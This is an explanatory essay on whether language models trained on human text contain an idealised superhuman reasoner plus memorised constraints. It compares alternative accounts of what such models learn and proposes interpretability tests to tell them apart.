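# Do language models trained on human text learn an idealised reasoner that could outperform people?

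## What is the claim that a text predictor contains an idealised reasoner?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text written by millions of people, including encyclopedias, scientific papers, forum arguments and computer code. One might expect such a model to be about as capable as those people and to repeat their mistakes. A rival idea is that a large enough model would contain a single reasoner better than any of them, plus a record of how each group of writers falls short of it. If so, the model writes like an ordinary person only because that record limits its output to that level, and further training might remove the limit.

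### How a text predictor learns

A program cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads a stretch of tokens and estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The training procedure then computes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token the author actually wrote. It adjusts the network's parameters slightly to reduce this loss, and moves on to more text. A base model is a model that has had only this training.

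The training procedure doesn't check whether the text is true. Suppose that 60% of authors continue the words "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra, 30% with Sydney and 10% with Melbourne. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an average loss of about 0.90 (using natural logarithms). A model that puts 98% on Canberra and 1% on each of the others has an average loss of about 1.85. The second model is far more accurate about Australia, but it does worse at the training task because its loss is about twice as high.

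The 0.90 is the entropy of the authors' answers, and no model can have a lower loss without more context. Nuño Sempere, reviewing a method for forecasting AI progress, splits the loss of language models in general the same way, into an irreducible entropy and a part due to the model not yet being a good enough mimic. For the overconfident model, the second part is about 0.96.

The best forecast depends on the preceding text. Nearly every author names Canberra as Australia's capital after a page of a geography textbook, but more of them name Sydney after a careless travel anecdote. So the loss falls if the network infers from the preceding text what sort of author is writing. A model's persona is the kind of author or character whose text it is producing. The loss depends only on the forecasts, not on how the network stores what it has learned about Australia and about careless travellers.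 The hypothesis is a guess about that storage.

To generate text, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Before each draw, the program adjusts the probabilities using a setting called temperature, T. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to sum to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and the well-fitted model writes Sydney in 30% of its answers, as the authors do. At T = 0.5 the probabilities of the three answers become about 78%, 20% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the probability of Canberra approaches 100%. Low temperature therefore makes this model more reliable than the people it imitates, even though it contains no better reasoner. If most authors had written Sydney, low temperature would have made the model give that wrong answer more often than they did.

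Chat assistants have also gone through post-training, a later round of training on chosen examples, human ratings or rewards. Some of this is still imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce recorded behaviour with no reward for doing a task well. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (Cunningham, 2023) points out that a model trained on paid writers' answers still imitates people, but a narrower set of them. The model may even lose some expertise, because the paid writers are not experts, while people who choose to write about a niche subject often are. Training on human ratings is different because it aims for answers that people judge to be good, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written.

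### The hypothesis as first posted

Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the 2019 paper *Risks from Learned Optimization*, proposed the hypothesis in a short post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. Van Merwijk asked what the simplest way to represent text by many different humans would be, in the limit of infinite model size and data. The suggested answer was "a single idealized super-human model", which does the reasoning, writing and recall of facts, together with "memorized constraints" on that model for particular groups of people and contexts. These constraints represent people's biases, their cognitive limitations and the subjects they know little about.

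The idealised-reasoner hypothesis is the claim that a large enough model of human text consists of an idealised reasoner and a set of constraints. The idealised reasoner is a single component that reasons and recalls better than the people who wrote the training text, and the network uses it no matter whom it is imitating. A constraint is stored information that makes the output show a given group's biases, errors or gaps in knowledge. In the Australian case, the reasoner would retrieve Canberra for every persona, and a constraint attached to careless travellers would change some of the output to Sydney.

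Van Merwijk called the idea speculative, and the only real evidence he offered was a vague analogy with a conjecture about double descent, a puzzling pattern in how the errors of neural networks change as the networks grow. He did not consider the hypothesis particularly likely after about a minute's thought, but added in an edit that it seemed somewhat more likely after two. In a follow-up post, *what kinds of algorithms do multi human imitators learn*, van Merwijk and Joar Skalse listed it with four alternatives, calling it "Generalized superhuman + lookup table of constraints". They had spent less than an hour on the list and thought that each entry was probably wrong.

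The original post also drew some implications for GPT-N, meaning some future model in OpenAI's GPT series. Reconstructed from van Merwijk's replies to a commenter, two of them run roughly as follows:

- In a context sufficiently out of distribution, that is, unlike anything in the training data, the model can draw on its full ability. Presumably this is because no memorised constraint covers such a context.
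- Fine-tuning, a short course of further training, can release the ability fairly quickly in a specific context. Presumably this is because the training only has to disable a constraint, where otherwise it would have to build a skill.

The implication about unfamiliar contexts seems the weaker of the two. Imitators tend to do badly in situations their training did not cover, which Cunningham describes as a common observation that researchers have used to explain weaknesses in generated text. Having no constraint would help only if the reasoner still worked in the unfamiliar context, and the hypothesis gives no particular reason to expect that. The network would also have to apply no constraint when the author is unclear, but it might equally well fall back on imitating a typical author.

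### Three claims that can come apart

The hypothesis makes three claims. The first is that the network holds one reasoner that serves all personas. The second is that it does so because a reasoner plus constraints is the simplest account of the data. The third is that someone can get the model to show the reasoner's ability by prompting, sampling or further training. Each claim could be true while another is false.

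A network might contain a shared reasoner for reasons that have little to do with overall simplicity. Training proceeds in small steps, so the network might reuse machinery it formed early on for one group's text when it later learns to model another group's. It is also possible that the simplicity claim is correct but no real network has the structure it describes. Van Merwijk's claim is about infinite size and infinite data, and applying it to any actual trained model requires a further argument.

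A commenter under the post argued that some version of the hypothesis almost has to be true for factual knowledge and programming. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia and learned more programming languages than any person, so all prompts together can extract more from it than any one person knows. The commenter thought it would be very odd if every method of extracting this knowledge, including further training, could reach only a human-sized portion at a time. Van Merwijk replied that the opposing view need not be so extreme, and might be only that no single prompt reaches everything the model has stored. For example, some knowledge might be accessible only when the prompt reads as though an American gun-rights activist wrote it.

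The commenter seems right that the network contains more facts than any person knows. But that does not settle the storage claim, which says that one component can use all of this knowledge at the same time. A network with a separate compartment for each group would also contain more facts than any person knows, but it might still be unable to combine facts from different compartments.

A model can give better-than-human answers without containing an idealised reasoner, as the low-temperature example shows. Cunningham derives five ways an imitator can beat the people it imitates, and two of them, averaging out noise and combining specialists' knowledge, don't require such a reasoner. Good performance alone is therefore weak evidence that a model contains one, and how weak depends on what "better than human" means.

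### Four senses of "better than human"

The hypothesis is about outperforming people at getting things right. The post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* concerns a different skill, which is forecasting what authors will write, including their errors. Even the best possible forecaster of the Australian sentence would give Sydney a probability of 30%.

Cunningham defines four benchmarks for that purpose. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each estimate the number of steps in a tower, which is 100, and the number of seats in a theatre, which is 200. The last column gives the average of each row's two squared errors.

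| | Steps (truth: 100) | Seats (truth: 200) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 102 | 208 | 34 |
| Ben | 114 | 202 | 100 |
| Cleo | 108 | 214 | 130 |
| Average of the three answers | 108 | 208 | 64 |

A model is superhuman in a given sense if its mean squared error is no higher than the benchmark for that sense. In the formulas, *a* is the true answer to a question, *âᵢ* is person *i*'s answer, *m* is the number of people, and E is the average over questions.

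| Sense | Benchmark | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Average error of the people | (1/m) Σᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 88 |
| Medium | Error of the people's averaged answer | E[(a − (1/m) Σᵢ âᵢ)²] | 64 |
| Strong | Error of the best person overall | minᵢ E[(a − âᵢ)²] | 34 (Ana) |
| Super-strong | Error of the best person on each question | E[minᵢ (a − âᵢ)²] | 4 (Ana on steps, Ben on seats) |

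The gap between 34 and 4 matters most for the hypothesis. A model that answers questions about towers as Ana would, and questions about theatres as Ben would, has an error of 4. It is far more accurate than any of the three people, but it reasons no better than they do. It only has to match each question to the right person, which a text predictor may do by default because people tend to write about what they know.

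The four values fall in a neat order in this example because all three people guess too high, and averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose instead that Ben had said 86 steps and Cleo 186 seats. Each person's errors would be the same size, so the weak, strong and super-strong values would not change. But the averaged answers would become about 98.7 and 198.7, and their error would drop from 64 to about 1.8. Cunningham notes that the averaged answer can do better or worse than the best person. With these altered guesses, it also does better than the best person on each question.

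This slightly complicates one of his conclusions. He thinks that imitation can easily produce superhuman performance in the weak, medium and strong senses by reducing noise and combining expertise, but that the super-strong sense would also require interpolating between different people's knowledge, starting from better prior assumptions than people have, or exploiting knowledge that people use but can't state. Yet averaging is enough for super-strong performance when three people's errors cancel. This exception probably matters less for a large crowd, because one of thousands of independent guesses at the number of steps will usually be almost exactly right by luck, so the error to beat shrinks towards zero.

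An idealised reasoner should reach the super-strong level on at least some questions, since by definition it reasons better than the people who wrote its training text. A model that meets only the other three benchmarks may be averaging its sources or selecting among them. On some tasks, nobody could observe super-strong performance. Cunningham gives the example of understanding language. A sentence means what people ordinarily take it to mean, so human judgement determines the right answer, and a model can at most agree with that judgement more consistently than individual readers do. A fair test of the hypothesis therefore needs questions whose answers do not depend on what people think, such as how many steps a tower has or whether a proof is valid.

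## What else might a model of many authors learn?

Many different networks could predict the same text equally well. Krishnan argues in *Epicycles All The Way Down* that more programs could print any one passage than there are possible passages of that length, so something besides matching the text must lead training to the true one. An idealised reasoner with constraints is one candidate for what the network learns. Van Merwijk and Skalse's follow-up post lists four others but omits a fifth, a network that contains no general reasoner.

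These accounts all lead to similar predictions about authors who resemble people in the training text, because each describes a way to fit that text well. The predictions can differ about authors unlike anyone in the text and about the effects of further training.

### A roulette player in a convent

Suppose the training text includes many nuns and many regular roulette players, but nobody who is both. Four in five of the players think a run of red makes black more likely. A prompt describes Sister Agnes, a nun who has played roulette every Friday for thirty years. Red has just come up six times in a row, and a friend asks her whether black is now more likely than usual. The correct answer is no, because the chance of black on a fair wheel with a single zero is 18/37, or about 49%, whatever the previous spins were.

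A well-fitted model gives "yes" a probability of 80% for an ordinary roulette player. Training has never penalised any forecast about Sister Agnes, so the model's answer for her depends on how it stored what it learned about nuns, gamblers and probability. Van Merwijk and Skalse used a similar case, a Zen Buddhist supporter of Donald Trump in a dataset where all his other supporters are Christian.

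### Separate models of people

The simplest alternative is that the network learns a lookup table of separate human models. It identifies the person or subculture behind the prompt and runs a subroutine used only for them. It has no entry for Sister Agnes. Van Merwijk and Skalse expect such a network to interpolate between people it does have entries for, and to still sound like a typical human. It would probably answer yes, perhaps with some of the disapproval that nuns express in writing about gambling. Fine-tuning could turn her into a slightly different person, but such a network contains no better reasoner for fine-tuning to expose.

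A second possibility is that the model learns a latent space of author types, a set of internal coordinates that describe what kind of person wrote the prompt. The network estimates the author's position in this space, and that position determines her beliefs, knowledge and attitudes on each topic, as well as which abilities are switched on or off. If the coordinates typical of roulette players suppress probability theory, Sister Agnes will answer yes, even though the network can do the calculation when the author is a statistician.

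Van Merwijk and Skalse think that fine-tuning could not easily make this network superhuman, because every position suppresses something. They seem to assume that the network works only at positions near those of real people. If each ability had its own coordinate, fine-tuning might raise all the coordinates together and reach a position that no human occupies.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) proposes something close to the latent-space account. He claims that language models sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations then control what the model writes. He illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a set B, and the remaining third, whom he calls O-type, believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions.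 Each article has a single author and doesn't state that author's type.

Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Of the articles the network then wrote, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author. A simple linear classifier identified the author's type from the network's internal state halfway through an article with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote A-type text 89% of the time. The network had therefore learned, without any labels, a representation of author type that controlled its output.

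At least one experiment on real text had a similar result. Andreas describes how Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single neuron came to track whether a reviewer liked the product, and fixing its value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

These experiments support the idea of author coordinates more than the idea that abilities are divided among authors. The encyclopedia's authors only recite propositions, so there is no reasoning for the network to share across authors or divide among them. The simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), who each write from their own expertise, would be better suited to testing whether abilities are divided. Andreas describes the evidence from real models as "narrow slices" of belief and intention.

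He disagrees with the idealised-reasoner hypothesis on one point. If the people who wrote a model's training text hold incompatible beliefs, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have any belief about a proposition, and he attributes beliefs only to the authors it imitates. An idealised reasoner would be a counterexample to this view, since it would retrieve Canberra as Australia's capital whichever author it was imitating.

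One of his examples could be read either way. Researchers asked models questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" and included some examples of truthful answers raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%. The prompt may have moved the model to a better-informed position in the latent space, or it may have removed a constraint on a shared reasoner. About 42% of the answers were still untruthful, which is some evidence against a reasoner with excellent recall, at least in the models of that time.

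### One reasoner that models the author

In another of van Merwijk and Skalse's accounts, the network contains a meta-reasoner, which works out what a given writer would say, something human writers mostly don't do. For example, it infers whether the writer knows a particular fact, or what someone who knew one thing but not another would say. It draws on a world model, a store of knowledge about people and everything else that is larger than any person's.

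This network could handle Sister Agnes by working out what her traits imply. After thirty years of Fridays she knows roulette, but she probably has no training in probability, so she is likely to think that black is due. She might add that God evens things out in the end. The network would again answer yes, but with a justification that nobody in the training text gave. Van Merwijk and Skalse suggest that reinforcement learning (training by reward) could change the meta-reasoner's description of the writer to someone who knows everything and is very rational. With a superhuman world model, the network could then outperform everyone in its training data.

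Their remaining account is a "superhuman super psychologist". This network reasons about the subject with the same kind of tools people use, and separately about who the writer is and what she would know, like a mathematician playing a gambler on stage. For Sister Agnes, it calculates that the chance of black is still 18/37, predicts that she would not realise this, and writes "yes". Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, reports a preliminary case that would fit this account. When told to be a preschool student, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 said it didn't know the square root of 27, though by default it answers correctly.

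The 2022 essay *Simulators*, by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares a text predictor to the laws of physics, and the characters in its output to objects that obey those laws. Physical laws apply even to arrangements of matter that have never occurred, and janus argues that a predictor that has learned how words combine can similarly simulate people who appear nowhere in its training data. The structure that all the text together reveals limits the predictor's ability, and this limit may be well above the ability of the best author.

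Janus's account is closest to the meta-reasoner on van Merwijk and Skalse's list, because a single body of general knowledge serves every author, including those with new combinations of traits. The match isn't exact, because janus rejects the idea of a role-player behind the characters and presumably wouldn't describe the network as deliberating about Sister Agnes. Her wrong answer is also less informative on this account, since a very powerful predictor can simulate a very confused person.

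Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, build on both Andreas and janus. In their view, a base model learns to simulate many personas, and post-training mainly selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They leave open whether the network also has goals apart from those of its personas. This question is separate from whether the network contains a better reasoner, because a network could be superhuman at probability and still have no aim beyond predicting text.

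### No general reasoner

The post leaves out the account in which the network consists of many local heuristics, narrow rules that each respond to some feature of the text and make certain words more likely. On this account, no component works out answers to questions in general or keeps a consistent description of the author. One rule might connect "roulette" and "six times in a row" with "due", while another connects "Sister" with religious vocabulary. Sister Agnes's answer would then depend on the wording of the question. If her friend asked about "independent trials", a rule learned from statistics textbooks might change her answer to no, although she is the same woman with the same education.

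*Against LLM Reductionism* opposes a family of views whose supporters call language models shallow and say that they match patterns or retrieve material from an enormous table. It quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who describes the underlying problem as "a lack of cognitive models of the world".

Some language model errors seem to come from local rules. Andreas quotes a passage generated by a version of GPT-3 in which the narrator says she never ate grilled cheese before her mother died, then remembers her mother always making it for her. Each sentence is ordinary on its own, but nobody with coherent beliefs would write them together. Marks and colleagues mention models that are generally good at mathematics but rank 9.11 above 9.9, and models that give bizarre answers to altered versions of famous riddles.

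Marks and colleagues attribute the strange errors of language models to limits on what the network can do, and don't think these errors show an absence of persona simulation. If a character in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the novelist may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. In their view, the models' errors are like the second case.

A constraint stores the mistakes of some group of people, so it cannot easily explain a mistake that no group makes. Errors like the one about 9.11 therefore suggest that whatever reasoner these models have is far from ideal in places, though it could still be a general reasoner that handles some notation badly. Good answers don't refute the local-heuristics account, because its supporters can always suppose that there are more rules. Searching for the rules directly, through experiments on the inside of a model,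 seems a better way to test that account.

### What models do with unusual combinations of traits

Several groups have given models personas somewhat like Sister Agnes, but asked them mostly about opinions. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, found that models were on average 9.7% less steerable towards personas whose traits rarely occur together than towards more typical ones. The gap was largest for political personas. Liu and colleagues suspect that the models generalise too much from demographic descriptions.

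In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) asked three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the answers of real American survey respondents. They were interested in people such as a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because she worries about the electricity grid's stability. The models tended to give generic answers. Given only a description of the person, they averaged 27% to 29% accuracy, and extra training on respondents' answers raised this to between 38% and 41%.

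A drift towards the typical answer fits the lookup table, the latent space and local heuristics better than the meta-reasoner, which should be able to work out what an unusual description implies. But the scores may be low because the models hardly used the descriptions. Before the extra training, all three models scored exactly 13.8% on political questions, which suggests that they were repeating some default answer. The models are also small, and the hypothesis is about the limit of very large models.

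*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a single trait shifts a model's preference between two answers, first by itself and then as part of a full profile of a person. In base models, the trait kept only 2% to 10% of its effect when it was part of a profile. The models might be bad at combining traits, or they might be relying less on each detail because they have more information about the person, as a good reasoner should. The study cannot separate either explanation from simpler effects of the prompt's length or the trait's position in it.

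A direct test would use questions with correct answers and would probably need base models. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that post-trained models sometimes refuse to play personas they treat as contradictory.

### Accounts that are hard to tell apart

The meta-reasoner and the psychologist are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both contain superhuman parts. Both would answer "yes" for Sister Agnes, and fine-tuning could make both superhuman. The difference is that the psychologist works out the correct answer even when imitating someone who gets it wrong, while the meta-reasoner can answer "yes" from its knowledge of gamblers without calculating anything. This difference largely disappears for expert authors. To predict the next line of a mathematician's new proof, either network has to work out what follows from the previous lines.

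An idealised reasoner with constraints may or may not behave differently from these two. If its constraint covers roulette players in general, it applies to Sister Agnes and she answers yes. If the network memorised separate constraints for much more specific groups, none covers a roulette-playing nun, and she answers correctly. Van Merwijk's original wording, about particular groups of people and contexts, allows both readings, so the hypothesis doesn't make a firm prediction here, even though he suggested that the reasoner's full ability might appear in unfamiliar contexts.

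A lookup table with enough entries and smooth interpolation would also look much like a latent space. One test that could distinguish these possibilities is to fine-tune the model on one group of authors' text with a common factual error corrected, then question it in the persona of a very different group. If the model has learned separate models of the authors, the second persona should still make the error. If it has a shared store of knowledge, the correction would be more likely to spread to that persona. If it relies on local heuristics, the correction should spread to similarly worded questions, whoever the author is.

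Fast improvement during fine-tuning would be compatible with most of the accounts if fine-tuning works even roughly like conditioning in probability theory, with the training examples serving as evidence about who is writing. Marks and colleagues discuss this view and think the strict version is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Suppose a model gives an 80% probability that Sister Agnes shares the gamblers' belief, and it predicts that believers will answer no 5% of the time and non-believers 95% of the time. One training example in which she answers no raises the probability that she is a non-believer to about 83%, and a second raises it to about 99%. The model would start answering correctly almost at once, even though fine-tuning had not removed any constraint on an idealised reasoner.

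In the table, the predictions for the psychologist and local heuristics, and the prediction for the latent space on unfamiliar prompts, are inferences from the descriptions above. The other predictions apply what van Merwijk and Skalse wrote to the example of Sister Agnes.

| Account | Unfamiliar prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of human models | Blends the people it has entries for; Sister Agnes probably answers yes | Produces a slightly different human |
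| Latent space of author types | Places her between known types; probably yes | Moves to another type; superhuman ability is hard to reach |
| Idealised reasoner with constraints | No if no constraint covers her; yes if the roulette players' constraint does | Releases superhuman ability fairly quickly in a chosen context |
| Meta-reasoner with a superhuman world model | Yes, with reasons worked out from her particular traits | Can reach superhuman ability by changing the description of the writer |
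| Superhuman psychologist | Yes, although the network has also worked out the correct answer | Can reach superhuman ability if the network stops hiding what the character doesn't know |
| Local heuristics | Yes or no, depending on the wording | Improves answers to prompts like the training examples, with little effect elsewhere |

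## What would make it true that one part is the reasoner and another the bias?

We can describe any behaviour as an ideal plus departures from it. For example, we can treat a stopped clock as a perfect clock plus a device that subtracts the time since it stopped. This description correctly predicts the position of the hands, but the clock contains neither part, so nobody could repair it by removing the device. The claim that a language model consists of an idealised reasoner and constraints is therefore empty unless something besides the model's output makes it true.

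Suppose a network names Canberra as Australia's capital when it imitates textbook authors, and Sydney when it imitates careless travellers. At least three descriptions fit:

- A reasoner retrieves Canberra, and a constraint changes this to Sydney for careless travellers.
- A reasoner retrieves Sydney, and a stored correction changes this to Canberra for textbook authors.
- The reasoner does nothing, and a list contains each group's answer.

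### Many explanations of the same choices

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a related result about people. They study inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring what someone wants from what they do. A person's policy, π, is what they would do in each situation. A reward function, R, gives the value of each action to that person, and a planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

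For example, Ravi chooses fruit when he orders his lunch a day ahead, but cake when he chooses at the counter. Most people would say he wants fruit and gives in to temptation. This explanation is the first row of the table, but every other row leads to the same two choices.

| Reward function: what Ravi wants | Planner: how he chooses |
|---|---|
| Fruit is worth 1 and cake 0 | Takes the higher value a day ahead; takes cake at the counter regardless |
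| Fruit is worth −1 and cake 0 | Takes the lower value a day ahead; takes cake at the counter regardless |
| Everything is worth 0 | Takes fruit a day ahead and cake at the counter, whatever their values |
| Whatever he takes is worth 1, and the alternative 0 | Always takes the higher value |
| Whatever he takes is worth −1, and the alternative 0 | Always takes the lower value |

Someone who wanted to help Ravi would bring him fruit if the first row were true and cake if the second were. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what Ravi would do in every situation, so watching him for longer would not show which row is true. They prove in one line that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. They choose a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs the policy, as in the third row.

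Preferring the simplest pair doesn't identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. That program can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The pairs in the last three rows are close to this minimum because they need only the policy and a few extra symbols. The second row is the first with two minus signs added, so those two pairs are almost equally complex. In a short talk about the result, Armstrong said that the simplest explanations of human behaviour tend to be ones like "humans are fully rational", which is the fourth row.

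The two authors also conjecture that the intended pair is more complex than these degenerate ones, mostly because of how much detail it must contain. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the size of every such effect. It would also have to settle which choices are mistakes, and people disagree about that across cultures, within them and even with their own earlier judgements.

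This part of the argument seems weaker, because a pair can be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate a complicated person's behaviour. If Ravi's brain contained a planner and a reward function, the shortest program for his behaviour might have the same two parts. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended one. But a difference of a few symbols would be a weak basis for deciding what he wants, especially since that difference depends on the programming language.

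Another objection is that the argument proves too much, because a similar argument can be made in physics. Someone could propose that the universe began empty and that its only law is a list of everything that happens, yet physicists still trust simplicity. The difference may be that physicists mainly want predictions, and all five rows predict Ravi's lunch equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out that attributing preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences is a different task from doing so in order to predict what people will do.

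### What carries over to language models

Armstrong and Mindermann separate what people want from how they choose, while the idealised-reasoner hypothesis separates good reasoning from error. In both cases, output alone doesn't determine the split. No record of a network's answers, however long, can show which of the three descriptions of the Australian case is correct. Simplicity doesn't obviously help either, since a reasoner that retrieves Sydney and has one correction is about as simple as a reasoner that retrieves Canberra and has one constraint.

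Factual questions are easier than preferences in one respect, because they have right answers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which observation alone cannot provide. We can't look up what Ravi truly wants, but we can check in an atlas that Canberra is the capital of Australia. A component that retrieves Sydney is therefore not an idealised reasoner about Australia. However, checking the answers doesn't show whether the network contains a reasoner with a constraint or only a list of answers.

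Researchers can look inside the network for what makes one part the reasoner and another the bias. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win the money, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confident play that he has the better hand. These motives are opposites, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a program, researchers could tell the motives apart by reading her code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%, while the other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%.

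Reading the code only works if a variable with a name like "card estimate" really is an estimate based on the cards. A trained network has no variable names, so a researcher has to work out what a component does by changing it and observing the effects. The network might also mix good reasoning and error so thoroughly that no component can be called the reasoner or the bias.

### Why the model of errors matters most

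A system that only predicts what people do can at best match them. To do better, it must know which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes this argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any series of observations. The observer must find any reasonable representation of roughly what that person wants. Christiano thinks that even this easy version of the problem is far from solved. In his view, a perfectly accurate model of human behaviour leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther", so the model of human error is "the main affair".

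Christiano notes that existing models of error tend to be very simple, and often treat mistakes as random noise around good choices. For the tower with 100 steps, such a model would give the average of Ana, Ben and Cleo's guesses, which was 108. Correcting that to 100 would require knowing that these people overestimate by about 8%, which can't be worked out from their guesses alone. Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He doubts that a full model of human imperfections would be easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour.

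In the idealised-reasoner hypothesis, the constraints serve as this error model, so they matter at least as much to the claim as the reasoner does. The training loss depends only on the forecasts, so a network would separate good reasoning from bad only if that made forecasting easier.

### Are human errors departures from a competence?

A model could more easily learn to separate the reasoner from the bias if people themselves had an underlying ability to reason well that other things interfered with. Cohen (1981), in *Can human irrationality be experimentally demonstrated?*, defended this kind of view against psychologists whose subjects kept failing tests of logic and probability. He used linguists' distinction between competence, which is what speakers know about their language, and performance, which includes their slips of the tongue. He argued that standards of good reasoning ultimately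 rest on people's own intuitions, so experiments could not show that people lack the competence behind those intuitions. *Reason and Rationality* describes the opposite interpretation, in which ordinary people lack the competence for many reasoning tasks and have to rely on simple heuristics that lead to biased answers.

In one test of logic, people judge whether "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals." It does follow, even though it is false. Suppose Petra answers that it doesn't follow. She may be using a faulty rule, such as accepting only arguments whose conclusions she believes. Defenders of human rationality have four other explanations for wrong answers like hers, and a model of Petra's writing would learn something different under each.

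| Explanation | Petra's case | What the model has to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Performance error | Her attention lapsed, and she would answer correctly tomorrow | Some randomness, which low temperature could remove |
| Computational limit | Ignoring what she knows about whales takes more working memory than she has | A limit that probably affects many tasks |
| Wrong standard | The experimenter is grading her by a standard that doesn't suit the task | No error, because she didn't make one |
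| Different reading | She thought the question was whether whales walk | How she reads such questions |

Lapses of attention should be roughly random, but people who fail one such test tend to fail others, so lapses probably explain only a few of the errors. Limited mental capacity explains more on some tasks. Psychologists including Keith Stanovich and Richard West have compared scores on such tasks with intelligence. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* puts the correlations at roughly 0.20 to 0.35 for a range of problems in probabilistic and scientific reasoning. Even a correlation of 0.35 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between people, so other causes must matter.

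Some evidence favours an underlying competence. Dawes (2000) notes in *A theory of irrationality as a "reasonable" response to an incomplete specification* that people are bad at producing logical conclusions but rather good at recognising which conclusions are rational. If the mind worked on principles unrelated to valid reasoning, people should be bad at both. Dawes suggests that people often fail to specify the whole problem when they try to solve it.

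On a third view, many biases may not be faults. Lieder (2020) redefines rationality as using strategies that make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing resources. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) argues that the same principles can explain both people's impressive abilities and their apparent irrationality. Suppose Cleo remembers a tower with 120 steps, starts from that number and adjusts it downwards a little at a time. She stops at 108 because a better guess isn't worth another minute's thought. Her method biases her guess upwards, but it may still be a sensible use of her time.

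If Cleo's method is typical, the hypothesis looks better in one way, because a single instruction to stop early could constrain many tasks, and removing it would improve all of them. But it looks worse in another, because the adjustment method produces Cleo's good guesses as well as her bad ones, so it isn't clear whether the method belongs to the reasoner or the constraint. Armstrong and Mindermann considered using resource limits to narrow down the possible planners, but thought this would be extremely difficult in practice and would wrongly assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

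This dispute about people doesn't settle what a network contains. Even if Petra has no competence in logic, a network could learn the correct rule from textbooks and store her answers as exceptions to it. And if she does have the competence, the network might still copy her answers without acquiring it.

### Three tests for a reasoner and its constraints

The three descriptions of the Australian case predict the same answers but different effects from changing part of the network. The hypothesis gains content if it includes predictions about such changes. The three tests below are a proposal for adding these predictions, and do not come from van Merwijk or any other author discussed above.

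One part of the network counts as the reasoner only if the network uses it to reason when imitating many different groups of people. To test this, a researcher could find a component that the network needs to calculate the chance of black at roulette when it imitates statisticians, disable it, and then question the network as it imitates a roulette player, a nun and a bank clerk. If the component is shared, the network should get worse in all of these roles at questions about chance that it used to answer correctly. If the network has a separate model of each group, it should get worse only when it imitates statisticians. The test has to use a reasoning task, because almost any account would allow all groups to share the same machinery for spelling and grammar.

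Removing a constraint must improve answers on many tasks, including tasks that weren't used to find it. If a researcher deletes whatever makes roulette players expect black after a run of red, the same persona should also do better on coin tosses and lottery numbers. The network with a Sydney reasoner would fail this test, because deleting its correction for textbook authors makes it less accurate. The network with a list would also fail, because deleting an entry leaves it with no answer to give. Researchers could use further training instead of deletion, as long as the training is too brief and narrow to teach the skill. Twenty examples about roulette might disable a constraint, but after a whole course in probability nobody could tell whether the network already had the ability.

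**Truth.** The change must bring answers closer to the truth, not just closer to another group's opinion. This is hard to check because some groups are better informed than others. If the network stops imitating Cleo and starts imitating Ana, its guesses about both the tower and the theatre improve. To pass, it would have to beat the best person on each question, with errors of less than 2 steps for the tower and less than 2 seats for the theatre. Attributing answers to a careful "Professor Smith" in the prompt made them more truthful, but this isn't enough to pass, because real professors also tend to give better answers than most people.

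The best questions for the truth test are ones that every group usually gets wrong in the same direction, because then neither a persona nor an average of people's answers could give the right answer. But someone must be able to verify the answers. Nobody can do that for a question like how to design a city, so Christiano's difficulty remains for such questions.

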